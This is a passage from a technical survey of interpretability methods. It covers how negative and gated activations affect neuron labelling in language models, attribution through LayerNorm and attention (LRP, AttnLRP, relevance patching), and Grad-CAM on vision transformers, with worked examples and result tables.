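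Splitting activations by sign doesn't remove the reliance on extreme values. Choi and colleagues mention that the behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their excerpts don't cover.

Many current pipelines still use only the highest activations. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method shows the explainer the top activating tokens and texts, with 24 tokens around each peak, and *np_max-act-logits* adds the ten output tokens with the highest scores (logits). This is sensible for a sparse autoencoder with non-negative codes, because its features have no negative activations to explain. It becomes a problem if someone applies the same method to gated neurons, which can also activate negatively. Cost is a weak reason to skip the negative activations, since EleutherAI, a research group with an open-source labelling pipeline, estimated that explaining 1.5 million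 GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300.

### Clamping the negative side

A missing label matters more if the model uses the unlabeled values. Kong and colleagues tested whether it does by removing negative pre-activations from a small set of neurons and measuring the damage.

They chose the neurons by the shape of their pre-activation distributions. They collected each neuron's pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean zero and variance one, and computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the largest distances are the "Wasserstein neurons". In models with GELU or SiLU, most of the unusual shape of these neurons' distributions lies below zero.

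These neurons also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues also measured this property directly, by dividing the difference between two outputs by the difference between their inputs. In Llama, the top 1% of neurons in each layer were largely the same by both measures (67% to 83% of the neurons on either list were on both). Selecting neurons by the second measure gave qualitatively the same results.

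The intervention replaces the pre-activation a of each chosen neuron with

a′ = max(a, 0)

just before the activation function. Kong and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, which all have gated MLPs with SiLU. There a is the gate input. Since SiLU(0) is 0, a clamped neuron contributes nothing when its gate is closed and works normally when it is open.

One control clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. A second addressed the possibility that any damaged model gets worse at grammar. It clamped the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until perplexity (lower is better) rose to its level after the main intervention. The main intervention clamped 1% of neurons, and matching its perplexity required clamping 40% in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

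Perplexity doubled when Kong and colleagues clamped the top 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral, and the top 5% in Qwen. They then clamped 1% and ran two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE. Both use pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measure how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The "other" rows below show the average score on eight tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

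| Model | Test | Original | Top 1% clamped | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama | Other | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral | Other | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
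| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen | Other | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

Llama's and Mistral's scores on TSE fell almost to chance. TSE focuses on subject–verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "any" and "ever" that are grammatical only in certain contexts. On BLiMP, which covers much more of English grammar, the two models dropped only four or five points. The matched control barely affected their grammar scores but lowered their scores on other tests more than the main intervention did. In Llama, those other scores fell by about 11 points under the control and 4 under the main intervention.

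Qwen doesn't show the same contrast. Its grammar scores fell less, and on the other tests the main intervention lowered scores slightly more than the control did (2.0 points against 1.7). The evidence for a special link between these neurons and grammar therefore comes mainly from Llama and Mistral.

A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model, suggests how negative values could help with grammar. Kong and colleagues looked for the pairs of similar inputs that the neuron separated most. Many of the pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much lower than the other. GELU turns a very negative input into almost zero and a mildly negative one into something like −0.15, so the two remain distinct for later layers. Clamping always erases this difference by setting both values to zero, so Kong and colleagues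 treat the link between such pairs and grammatical errors as only suggestive.

They also reversed the negative outputs of the top 2% of neurons instead of removing them, and perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing a value changes it by twice as much as zeroing it, so some extra damage is expected. But such a large increase is hard to explain if the negative outputs are only noise around zero.

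### What the clamping experiment leaves open

The negative range matters far less for most neurons. Clamping a random 1% never moved a score in the table by more than 0.3 points, and the matched control did serious harm in Llama and Mistral only when it included 40% or 50% of the neurons. Even for Wasserstein neurons, zeroing the positive pre-activations hurt perplexity more than zeroing the negative ones, so a tool that reads only the positive side probably captures the larger part of what such a neuron does.

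The negative range can be causally important and still be hard to describe. Kong and colleagues found some readable cases in Pythia: one neuron separates "and" from other tokens, another picks out past-tense verbs, and another picks out determiners. They found these patterns by comparing pairs of tokens. A list of the lowest pre-activations might not reveal them, because the gap between a mildly and a strongly negative value is often what matters. Kong and colleagues didn't build an automatic labeller for such neurons.

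The experiment also concerns different values from those Choi and colleagues labelled. Clamping the gate input still allows a gated neuron to produce large negative activations whenever its gate is open.

### The four sign combinations of a gated neuron

Each of a gated neuron's two inputs can be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| Gate input | Ungated input | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
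|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 | adds a lot of the output vector |
| 3 | −4 | −11.4 | subtracts a lot |
| −1.28 | 4 | −1.1 | subtracts a little |
| −1.28 | −4 | 1.1 | adds a little |

A list of the highest activations will usually contain only cases from the first row. Labelling both signs adds cases from the second. Cases from the last two rows, which Kong and colleagues' clamp removes, stay hidden either way because open gates produce larger values.

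In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that separates the four cases. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens, counted how often each case occurred for each neuron, and saved the 16 strongest examples of each case. One neuron in the last layer has output weights that point toward the word "again" and two input vectors that point away from it. Its gate is open and its ungated input is negative on 67.7% of tokens. In the strongest examples of this case, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both inputs are positive, there is no obvious pattern.

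The clear pattern appears when both inputs are negative, which happens on 17.34% of tokens. In the strongest examples, "again" is often the correct next word or a plausible one, as after "once". The residual stream already points toward "again", which makes both inputs negative. Their signs cancel, so the neuron slightly strengthens "again".

The same neuron also shows that the sign of an activation can be arbitrary. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze described it with the signs of the ungated and output weights reversed, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. In their version, the "again" cases have negative activations and the "instead" cases have positive ones. A tool that lists only the highest activations would find "instead" under one convention and no pattern under the other, missing "again" under both.

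Their 2025 paper also classified neurons from the weights alone, by comparing the directions a neuron reads with the direction it writes. If the ungated input weights and the output weights point in similar directions (a cosine above 0.5), the neuron strengthens the direction it detects, which they call enrichment. If the weights point in roughly opposite directions (a cosine below −0.5), the neuron performs depletion. Classifying neurons by whether the gate weights also align with the output weights gives six classes in all. In all 12 models, the early-middle layers tend toward enrichment and the last layers toward depletion.

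In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons write to a direction they also read, and more than 80% of those do "conditional enrichment", in which the gate responds to a different direction. For example, the gate might detect that a verb is likely to come next, while the other two vectors both point toward "review". When the gate is open, the neuron adds "review" if it was already present. When the gate is slightly closed, SiLU is negative and the neuron subtracts "review" instead. A class derived from the weights therefore describes what the neuron does when its gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze say they picked their individual examples for readability, all from the last few layers.

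### Finding the sign in the weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that finds a neuron's components without running text through the model. It searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions that score a few vocabulary tokens very high or very low and leave the rest near the middle. After finding one direction, it masks the tokens responsible and searches again, up to 50 times. To label the neuron, a language model then describes the directions, using their top tokens and some example texts.

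One neuron in Gemma-2-2B reaches an activation of +2.76 on code and technical text about negation, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE finds gate directions for both "negative" and "until", so either subject can open the gate. The ungated input is then positive for the first (+1.76) and negative for the second (−2.25). The neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when it is negative. A label based only on positive activations would miss the negative response, which is the stronger of the two.

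Avrahamy and colleagues write separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. They compared several ways of combining the directions on 20 Llama neurons. For positive activations, a description that used only the positive-leaning ungated directions won 78.3% of its comparisons, while one that used all the ungated directions won 35.0%. For negative activations, the equivalent figures were 57.5% and 37.5%. Splitting by sign seems to help, though the test was small.

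Avrahamy and colleagues also compared ROTATE's final descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues on 150 neurons, using a language model as judge. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Both methods label positive and negative activations, so ROTATE's advantage probably comes from covering weaker activations. However, Avrahamy and colleagues treat the gate as a switch that controls whether the neuron fires, so their account does not treat the two closed-gate cases separately.

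### Small contributions from many closed gates

At any token, most gates are closed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report that 62% to 83% are closed across ten gated models. Each closed neuron contributes little, but the contributions can add up.

Their explanation for cancellation between layers relies on closed neurons whose ungated input and output weights point the same way. These neurons account for 71% to 140% of an MLP's opposition to what the previous layer wrote. The share can exceed 100% because similar neurons with open gates reinforce what that layer wrote.

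This makes "enrichment" a somewhat misleading summary of what a neuron does over a whole text. The neuron may strongly add a concept on the texts in its label, while on most other tokens it weakly removes whatever it detects of that concept. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) measured the combined effect of reading and writing and found that most neurons oppose the direction that activated them. Closed gates partly explain why this result differs from the weight-based classes. But according to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, most neurons in the middle layers still oppose that direction when Oh and colleagues scale the closed-gate values toward zero, so something else must contribute.

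Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested whether a model needs these values. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually scaling its closed-gate outputs to zero. The cancellation disappeared: the cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions went from −0.184 to +0.021. The model's loss on their evaluation texts ended 0.165 nats higher. They also trained small models without closed-gate outputs from the start. These models needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary ones reached after 5.7 billion.

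Clamping Llama's negative pre-activations after training can't show whether language models need them in general. Llama depends on them partly because it learned with them available, and a model trained without them might handle grammar some other way. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports a similar result for large positive gate values. Suppressing them in trained models raised the loss, by up to 0.96 at the larger of two scales, yet models trained without them performed almost as well. But someone labelling neurons in an existing model needs to know what that model depends on, even if another model could do without it.

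### Are neurons in vision transformers more mixed?

People often claim that single neurons in vision transformers mix more unrelated concepts than neurons in CNNs do. Nobody seems to have tested this on both positive and negative activations, and the effect of leaving out one sign depends on which values the comparison uses.

Ignoring negative activations probably matters little for the MLP neurons of an ordinary vision transformer, because they use GELU without a gate, like GPT-2's, and their activations barely go below zero. Examining only the highest activations still misses weak responses, but this is also true for a CNN.

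The problem is larger if "neuron" means a coordinate of the residual stream or an MLP neuron with a gate. Suppose one coordinate reaches +5 on wheels and −5 on dogs. A list of its highest values shows only wheels, so the coordinate appears to represent a single concept. A list ranked by absolute value shows both but mixes them together, which hides the fact that each sign has a clear meaning. A ReLU channel in a ResNet can't use negative values to represent a second concept, so a CNN would need two channels to represent both. Comparing the architectures only by their highest activations could therefore understate how much neurons in vision transformers mix concepts.

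A fairer comparison would label and score the positive and negative sides of each transformer neuron separately, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama. If the positive side alone still covered more unrelated concepts than a CNN channel, the claim would hold. If the extra concepts appeared only after combining the two sides, the difference would mostly reflect that transformer neurons have two directions to use and CNN channels have one.

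## Sending relevance backward through LayerNorm and attention

An attribution method explains a single output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. If a classifier rates "a dull plot but superb acting" as positive, the method might give −2 to "dull", +5 to "superb" and small amounts to the other words. Such scores are easiest to interpret when they add up to the output they explain, a property called conservation. Two common methods have this property on simple ReLU networks but not on transformers. The usual fix is to treat some of the values the transformer computes as constants.

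### Why scores add up in a ReLU network

The simpler method is gradient × input. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output f changes as input xᵢ changes, and the method multiplies it by the input's value:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Take the network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) with inputs 2 and 1. Its output is 9 and its gradient is (6, −3). Multiplying each input by its gradient gives scores of 12 and −3, which add up to 9.

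In a ReLU network without biases, which are constants added to a neuron's sum, each input's score is its value times its gradient, and the scores add up to the output. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every pre-activation, every activation and the output by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c to 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). With biases, the input scores may not add up to the output. For example, ReLU(x + 1) outputs 3 when x is 2, but the score for x is only 2, and the remaining 1 comes from the bias.

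Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015 for image classifiers, starts from the output and works backward one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its pre-activation:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

In the example, the pre-activation of 3 is the sum of 4 and −1, so the relevance of 9 splits into 12 and −3, as before. Implementations usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

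Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrote gradient × input as a set of LRP rules, one for each layer. This let them test separately whether each part of a transformer conserves relevance, and they found that LayerNorm and attention do not.

### How LayerNorm loses relevance

LayerNorm divides a vector by its own standard deviation, so scaling the input has almost no effect on the output. Without the learned gain and bias, it computes

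y = (x − μ)/√(Var + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the input is multiplied by c, this becomes

y(c) = c(x − μ)/√(c²·Var + ε)

and the derivative at c = 1 is

dy/dc = y·(1 − Var/(Var + ε)) = y·ε/(Var + ε)

The relevance scores of LayerNorm's inputs therefore add up to only ε/(ε + Var) of the relevance that arrived at its outputs. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains. The same calculation applies to RMSNorm, with the mean square in place of the variance.

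The individual scores can still be nonzero. In the earlier example, LayerNorm turned (4, 2, 0, 6) into about (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). If a model's output were the last of these entries, 1.34, gradient × input would give the four inputs scores of −0.72, −0.09, 0 and 0.80. These scores sum to zero, apart from rounding, but a heatmap of them would look ordinary.

Some relevance bypasses LayerNorm through the skip connection. In z + Attention(LN(z)), the relevance assigned to z passes straight back, and only the relevance assigned to the attention output goes back through LayerNorm. If that relevance cancels out there, the total can have the wrong sign. Suppose z contributes −2 and attention contributes +5, for an output of 3. Without the +5, the remaining scores add up to −2.

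Many transformers apply a LayerNorm just before the output, and no skip connection bypasses it. BERT applies LayerNorm after each addition, so relevance in BERT has to pass through every LayerNorm.

### Why attention breaks the sum

An attention head outputs a weighted average of token vectors, but the weights also depend on those vectors. If every vector doubles, the values being averaged double, but the query–key scores quadruple because the query and key both double. The output therefore doesn't scale in proportion to the input, so the argument used for ReLU networks doesn't apply.

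Ali and colleagues derived that when the token vectors and the query–key scores average zero, the error is twice the covariance between them, multiplied by the gradient at the head's output. The error can be positive or negative, so a head may receive too much credit or too little.

### Freezing the weights and the scale

Their repair treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's factor 1/√(Var + ε) as constants while computing the gradient. In the PyTorch library, this takes a call to detach(), which keeps a number's value but blocks gradients from passing through it. Gradient × input then runs as usual. On the four-number example, it now gives −0.45, −0.22, 0 and 2.01, which add up to 1.34.

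Ali and colleagues define N in the LayerNorm rule as the number of tokens, but a transformer's LayerNorm averages over the entries of one token's vector. Code written from the printed formula can therefore average over the wrong dimension. Calling detach() inside the model's own LayerNorm avoids this problem.

To test the scores, they started from a blank input and added the original parts back, highest-scoring first, recording the probability of the correct class at each step. A larger area under the resulting curve means the method found the important parts sooner. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, BACE contains molecules, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, which they converted into graphs of small patches.

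| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | .624 | .324 |
| Gradient × input | .847 | .920 | .646 | .942 |
| Attention weights frozen | .855 | .911 | .645 | .942 |
| LayerNorm scale frozen | .907 | .935 | .702 | .947 |
| Both frozen | .908 | .939 | .707 | .948 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from freezing LayerNorm. Freezing attention alone made results on IMDB slightly worse. Freezing attention helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. On SST-2, the error in this test was 2.10 for plain gradient × input, 1.78 with only LayerNorm frozen, and 1.56 with both frozen.

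On MNIST, the unrepaired scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, meaning that their total tended to fall as the output rose. Ali and colleagues called this surprising and gave no specific cause, though sign reversals like the one in the skip-connection example could produce it. The unrepaired scores still ranked the patches almost as well as the repaired ones (.942 against .948). They would therefore often have identified the patch that mattered most, but not how much of the output each patch supplied.

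### What frozen attention leaves out

Attention weights come from queries and keys, so freezing the weights assigns zero relevance to the query-key path. The scores can show which tokens supplied information, but not why the head attended to them.

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 0 and 10. The head outputs 2. With frozen weights, the first token scores 0 and the second scores 2. But if the first token were removed, the second would receive all the attention and the output would rise to 10. The first token's score of 0 doesn't reflect this effect.

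Freezing LayerNorm's scale has a similar drawback. A very large entry in a token's vector increases the standard deviation and shrinks every other entry, and the frozen version leaves out this effect. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, which gives the rule a formal basis but doesn't restore the missing effect.

Comparing the model's outputs before and after freezing won't reveal any of this, because detach() changes only the gradients. The outputs match exactly.

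The omission affects what can be concluded from the scores. Ali and colleagues used their method to look for gender bias in how DistilBERT, a small language model, rated film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Among individual names, "lee", "barry" and "coen" raised the rating the most, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that lowered it the most. These scores measure what each name contributed through its value vectors. If a name also changed the rating by drawing attention away from other words, the scores would miss that effect because the method treats the attention weights as fixed.

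### Rules for softmax and matrix products

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) also sends relevance through the attention weights. It keeps the frozen scale for LayerNorm and adds two rules.

When two numbers are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. In the two-token example, the output of 2 comes entirely from 0.2 × 10, so the value gets 1 and the attention weight gets 1. The rule for softmax then passes relevance from the weights A to the query–key scores z:

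R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

Query–key scores of 1.39 and 0 produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first score therefore receives relevance of 1.39 × (0 − 0.8 × 1) = −1.11, and the second receives 0. AttnLRP splits the −1.11 equally between the query and the first token's key. The first token now has negative relevance, which correctly indicates that it lowered the output.

The total is now 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, but the output was 2. Achtibat and colleagues accept this kind of gap. Softmax gives every token a weight of 1/N even when all N scores are zero, so they attribute part of the relevance to a hidden bias. Earlier methods forced the softmax step to conserve relevance. In one question-answering example, this produced scores as large as 10¹⁵ and a heatmap that looked like random noise, while the scores from AttnLRP and from freezing stayed between −4 and 4.

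The half-and-half rule has a different weakness, which is that the relevance it assigns depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and in both, setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove the whole 24.

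They also built two small image classifiers that had the same weights and outputs but multiplied their attention matrices in different orders. The two classifiers' AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. Neither classifier had a softmax. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this particular reordering.

### Freezing compared with AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with freezing by removing words in order of relevance. Their score is the gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant first. On Llama 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for freezing. The largest difference was on Mixtral 8x7b, where the highest-scoring token fell inside the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with freezing. Mixtral also has softmaxes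 and products outside attention, so this result doesn't depend only on how attention weights are handled. They describe the difference on standard vision transformers as minimal.

You et al. tested the relevance scores more directly by masking one token at a time in BERT and correlating the resulting changes in output with the scores. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, freezing reached a correlation of 0.52 and AttnLRP 0.22. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they instead removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and behind on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

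Surprisingly, a method that leaves out the query–key path by freezing the attention weights predicts the effect of masking better than one that includes it. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule is a poor approximation because it relies on how the weights respond to tiny changes, and removing a whole token is a large change. If they are right, a bad estimate of the path's contribution can hurt the predictions more than omitting the path does.

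Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison across models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms. The table gives the share of sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest attribution scores.

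| Model | Random | Gradient × input | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .080 | .292 | .688 | .775 |
| BERT-large | .080 | .212 | .560 | .641 |
| GPT-2 small | .277 | .262 | .738 | .705 |
| GPT-2 XL | .277 | .321 | .823 | .779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | .241 | .365 | .690 | .884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .241 | .377 | .747 | .885 |

Unrepaired gradient × input was close to random on GPT-2, so the ranking failed too, unlike on MNIST. AttnLRP did better than freezing on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 (.867 on the small model and .885 on XL). It also freezes attention, and it doesn't trace relevance back through the MLPs. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ.

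Their test assumes that a good explanation points to the subject. A model could also use a word such as "these" to choose the plural, and the test would then count a correct explanation as a mistake. This problem affects every method in the table, but not necessarily to the same degree.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports another result in favour of freezing. Its attribution method, which holds attention fixed, scored 0.711 on a vision transformer for placing relevance on the right part of the image. Letting ordinary gradients through the attention block lowered the score to 0.624. That version didn't use AttnLRP's rules, so the drop isn't direct evidence against AttnLRP.

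The published results don't settle which method to use for a new model. Researchers can't use frozen weights to find out why a head attended to a token. If they only want to rank input words, they can run both methods and check a sample of the scores by masking.

### Keeping only positive relevance

Researchers had sent relevance through transformers before either of these methods. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads and stopped at the layer that contained them, so it produced no scores for the input words. Chefer and colleagues carried relevance back to the input but discarded negative values at two stages.

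Their rule for linear layers ignores negative contributions. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation of 2 is the sum of 5 and −3. Ordinary LRP would divide two units of relevance into 5 and −3, while their rule gives both units to the first input and none to the second. Older versions of LRP already did this on ReLU networks, and it prevents very large scores of opposite sign.

The other stage combines the attention heads. For each head, the method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by that weight's gradient and sets negative products to zero, which removes any connection that counted against the chosen class. It then averages the heads and multiplies the resulting tables together across layers. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "dog" could highlight the dog but couldn't show that the cat lowered the score.

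Chefer and colleagues mistakenly attribute the negative values in transformers to activation functions such as GELU, as Kowal and colleagues did for attention keys.

The final numbers are no longer shares of the output either. Achtibat and colleagues point out that multiplying relevance by the gradient gives something closer to an average of squared relevance. In a later version, Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP and used only attention weights and gradients, again keeping just the positive products. When Ali and colleagues tested that version by adding words back, it scored .821 on SST-2, below even unrepaired gradient × input at .847. On the MNIST graphs it scored .426 against .942, and it assigned much of the relevance to the background.

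### Relevance patching

The same rules can score a model's internal components. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce some behaviour. The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its activation from a different prompt and measures the change in output. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient.

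The estimate can be very poor, partly because of LayerNorm. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP. The resulting method, relevance patching, freezes LayerNorm's scale and applies the half-and-half rule to the products in gated MLPs. Without that rule, gradient × input would credit each factor with the full product, counting it twice.

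They also hold Φ(x) constant in the GELU activation function, x·Φ(x). This matters most for negative inputs. At GELU's lowest point, the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives the neuron's input no relevance. With Φ(x) held constant, gradient × input equals the neuron's output, −0.17.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "After Tom and Ana went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ana". They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swapped roles. The table gives the correlation with true activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

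| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, relevance patching was nearly as good as activation patching, while attribution patching was useless. The gain was smaller on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where a correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 means many components would still be ranked in the wrong order.

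Their list of rules for transformers includes freezing the attention weights, but they didn't use that rule in the experiments, so applying the whole list would be a different method from the one that produced these numbers. The results fit Ali and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm is the main problem, but the experiment changed several rules at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

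Earlier work on Pythia-70M found that a small number of sparse autoencoder features accounts for most of the model's subject–verb agreement. That work used integrated gradients, a slower method than relevance patching that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Relevance patching supports the same conclusion, at least on this one small model. Using it, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues again found that about 100 features were enough for most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it with individual neurons took about 1,500.

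### Layers without a rule

Some attribution methods, such as KernelSHAP, need no rules for particular layers. KernelSHAP hides parts of the input, reruns the model and estimates each part's share of the output. This works on any architecture but is slow. Achtibat and colleagues ran it with the Captum library, using 2,000 altered inputs per image, and left it out of their tests on large language models because of the computation required.

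DeepLIFT, like LRP, works backward through the network with local rules, so any implementation has to handle layers for which it has no rule. It can stop with an error, print a warning and continue, or silently use the ordinary gradient. The last option is the most dangerous when porting to a new architecture, because the scores will look normal.

Code that relies on detach() gives no warning when it misses a layer, because any unmodified layer keeps its ordinary gradient. For example, a script might freeze the scale in PyTorch's standard LayerNorm class, while the model defines its own RMSNorm. The script then finds nothing to freeze, runs without an error and returns uncorrected gradient × input scores.

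A single normalization layer is a quick test for any of these tools, including the DeepLIFT implementations in Captum and SHAP. With the input (4, 2, 0, 6), an all-zero reference input and the last entry of LayerNorm's output as the target, the scores should add up to about 1.34. A total near zero means the tool has fallen back on the gradient.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that the software records for computing gradients. A new type of layer needs no rule of its own if it consists of operations that already have rules.

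Arras and colleagues suggest testing a whole model with frozen attention by setting every bias to zero and checking that the input scores add up to the output. The check is less suitable for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule loses some relevance even without biases. According to *Revisiting LRP* (2025), existing versions of LRP for transformers also break conservation because they overlook position embeddings, losing the relevance that comes from a token's place in the sequence.

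Relevance can add up to the correct total and still go to the wrong inputs. In the multiplication example, 6, 6 and 12 add up to 24, and so do 12, 6 and 6.

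## Turning patch tokens into heatmaps

Relevance propagation sends scores all the way back to the input. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method for image classifiers, stops at a late layer and uses that layer's grid to show where things are in the image. A convolutional network already has this grid, but with a vision transformer the researcher has to build it from patch tokens, and how they do so can greatly change the heatmap.

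### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the gradient of a class score y with respect to every value in the last convolutional layer. They average these gradients over the Z grid positions, which gives each channel k a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aᵢₖ

Here Aᵢₖ is the value of channel k at position i. They then add up the weighted channels at each position and apply ReLU:

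heatᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵢₖ)

Suppose a network has two channels and four positions. It averages each channel and computes the class score as twice the first average minus the second. If the channels contain (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4, 0), the score is 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1. The gradient is 0.5 everywhere in the first channel and −0.25 everywhere in the second. Weighting the channels by these gradients and summing them at each position gives 2, 0, −1 and 0. These values add up to the score. ReLU then turns them into 2, 0, 0 and 0.

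The third position counted against the class, but the heatmap leaves it blank, just like the fourth, where both channels are zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for evidence in favour of a class and expected negative positions to belong to other objects. Without the ReLU, their heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located it less accurately.

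Averaging the gradients loses nothing in this example, because the gradient is the same at every position. This also holds for any network that averages its last feature maps and then applies a linear layer, as a ResNet does. When other layers come in between, the gradients can vary by position. If a channel has the value 3 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1, its average gradient is zero and it drops out of the heatmap, although its contributions were 3 and −3. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids the problem by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

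### Building a grid out of tokens

On a base-size vision transformer, the port drops the class token, arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid and treats each token's 768 coordinates as channels. Both formulas then work unchanged. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, from the popular software library pytorch_grad_cam, gives instructions for this.

Reshaping the patch tokens discards nothing if they are in the expected order, but dropping the class token can discard evidence the classifier uses. Suppose the class token collects evidence of a dog in layer 6 and carries it through the residual stream to the classifier. A heatmap computed from the patch tokens in layer 12 misses that evidence because it has already moved to the class token.

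On a transformer, channel activations can be negative too, so a channel with a negative weight can add heat, which it can't do on a ResNet. For example, a weight of −2 and an activation of −3 add 6. The sum over channels can also be negative everywhere, in which case ReLU leaves a blank heatmap. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large comparison of attribution methods, used absolute values for this family of methods on transformers because the maps "would otherwise often be empty". Taking absolute values fills the heatmap, but the heatmap then no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

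### Why the last layer's patches get no gradient

The last feature map is the natural choice on a ResNet, but it can't work on a standard vision transformer because the classifier uses only the class token. Changing a patch token after the last layer doesn't change the output, so its gradient is zero, which makes every channel weight zero and the heatmap blank. Cheng (2025) points out that training doesn't shape these final patch vectors either.

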